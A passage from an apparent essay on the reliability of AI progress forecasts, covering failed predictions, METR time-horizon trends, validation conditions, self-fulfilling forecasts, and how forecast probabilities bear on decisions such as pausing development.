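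Some public predictions were also far too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts one success among five settled forecasts. The failures include predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its count is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Forecasts that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output were correct. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

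Forecasters therefore tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests, but the boldest predictions about its effects on work came true late or not at all, so it would be a mistake to correct every forecast by moving it earlier.

The many wrong forecasts of test scores are also not independent of each other. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, and Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. One wrong judgement about a trend can make a whole set of forecasts wrong, as happened with the American forecasts for 2000, which missed the change in energy use.

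A good short-range record would not settle the long-range question either. In the calculation above, the two curves with a first doubling of 7 months both start at 12 hours. After 13 months, the one with a constant doubling time has reached about 43 hours and the accelerating one about 46, a difference far too small for METR's test to detect, but they reach 100 working years nearly four years apart. Eighteen months of results can show that a forecaster's rate of progress was wrong, but they can hardly show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking.

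### The conditions for validation

Hodges and Dewar's four conditions were that people can observe the situation, that it stays constant over time, that it stays constant when factors the model omits vary, and that accurate data are plentiful.

Test scores and revenue are easy to observe, but much of the rest of AI progress happens inside companies, and Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. The milestones are also hard to observe because they depend on hypothetical choices. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher might never dismiss its human staff, so outsiders could disagree about whether it had reached the milestone.

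Constancy over time is the condition that AI most clearly fails. The introduction of reasoning models roughly doubled the pace of progress, and the forecasts concern a shift from people to AI doing the research. The AI Futures Model includes AI's growing share of the work in its equations, so its modellers need only assume that the rules governing this shift stay constant. But they have to infer those rules from a period when people still did most of the research.

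The model also leaves out events that could greatly change the pace of AI progress, such as a war, a financial crisis or a shortage of chips, and its forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. An analyst can treat the forecasts as conditional on none of these happening, but then a wrong date would not necessarily count against the model.

METR's time horizon data go back only to systems from 2019, and the recent measurements are the least precise. Modelers have only one history of AI to learn from, and the pace of progress has changed perhaps twice.

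AI progress therefore fails most of the test, but unlike the forty-year electricity forecast, a forecast for 2027 can soon be checked, and the forecasters revise their estimates several times a year. Modellers can use this feedback to find errors quickly, as they did in November, but not to measure the error of a forecast about AI that no longer needs human researchers, because there are no data from such a period.

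### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing an AI forecast may help bring about or prevent the outcome it predicts, as with the planner's forecast of electricity demand. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. They compare this with Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the number of components on a chip. Manufacturers then planned around it because they expected to lose to rivals if they fell behind. Moore himself called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

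A forecast can also lead people to resist what it predicts. After making theirs, Lifland and colleagues called on companies to pause or substantially slow developing the most advanced AI. If governments agreed and no Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, the missed date would be little evidence against the model.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises some scenarios of gradual harm from AI for leaving out how people would react. In those scenarios, each harm contributes to the next, and society moves towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people act on what they expect AI to do, so political conflict could begin before the technology arrives. His evidence is mostly historical analogy, which makes the reaction plausible but does not show how large it would be. Nobody has measured how much any AI forecast has changed investment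 or policy, so modellers have little basis for adding the effect to their equations.

### Probabilities or a map of assumptions

The case for attaching probabilities to these models is stronger than it was for emissions in 2100, because forecasters can be scored within months and a probability shows how badly a model has failed. Kokotajlo's August distribution gave a figure of 1.7 a probability of less than 4 per cent, so the modellers knew that something needed fixing. If the AI Futures Project had published only a set of plausible scenarios, one of them might have included 1.7, and nobody would have had to explain it.

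The opposing view is that the probabilities mainly reflect the forecasters' assumptions. Small changes to the growth curve or the required time horizon move the dates by years, and the data are not enough to determine either. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI had moved from about 2027 to about 2030, and within a year the project's forecasts for its own research milestone were back in 2027. On this view, the model is useful because it shows which assumptions lead to early dates, and therefore what researchers should investigate.

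Both cases are partly right. The project's 35 to 65 per cent is a reasonable way to state what a group of informed people believe, and others can argue with it, but it is not a measured frequency. The share of simulation runs that reach a milestone deserves less weight than the forecasters' overall judgement, because every run uses the same equations.

The precision a forecast needs depends on the decision. Suppose a government can prepare for Top-Expert-Dominating AI at a cost of 1 and so avoid a loss of 20 if it arrives before 2028. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 5 per cent, so officials can follow RAND's advice and leave the exact figure open. Now suppose a long pause in development would cost 10 and avoid the same loss. The pause is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50 per cent, which lies inside the forecasters' range, so officials cannot avoid the argument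 about probabilities. They would also need to know how far a pause would reduce the danger, which a forecast that assumes no slowdown does not estimate.
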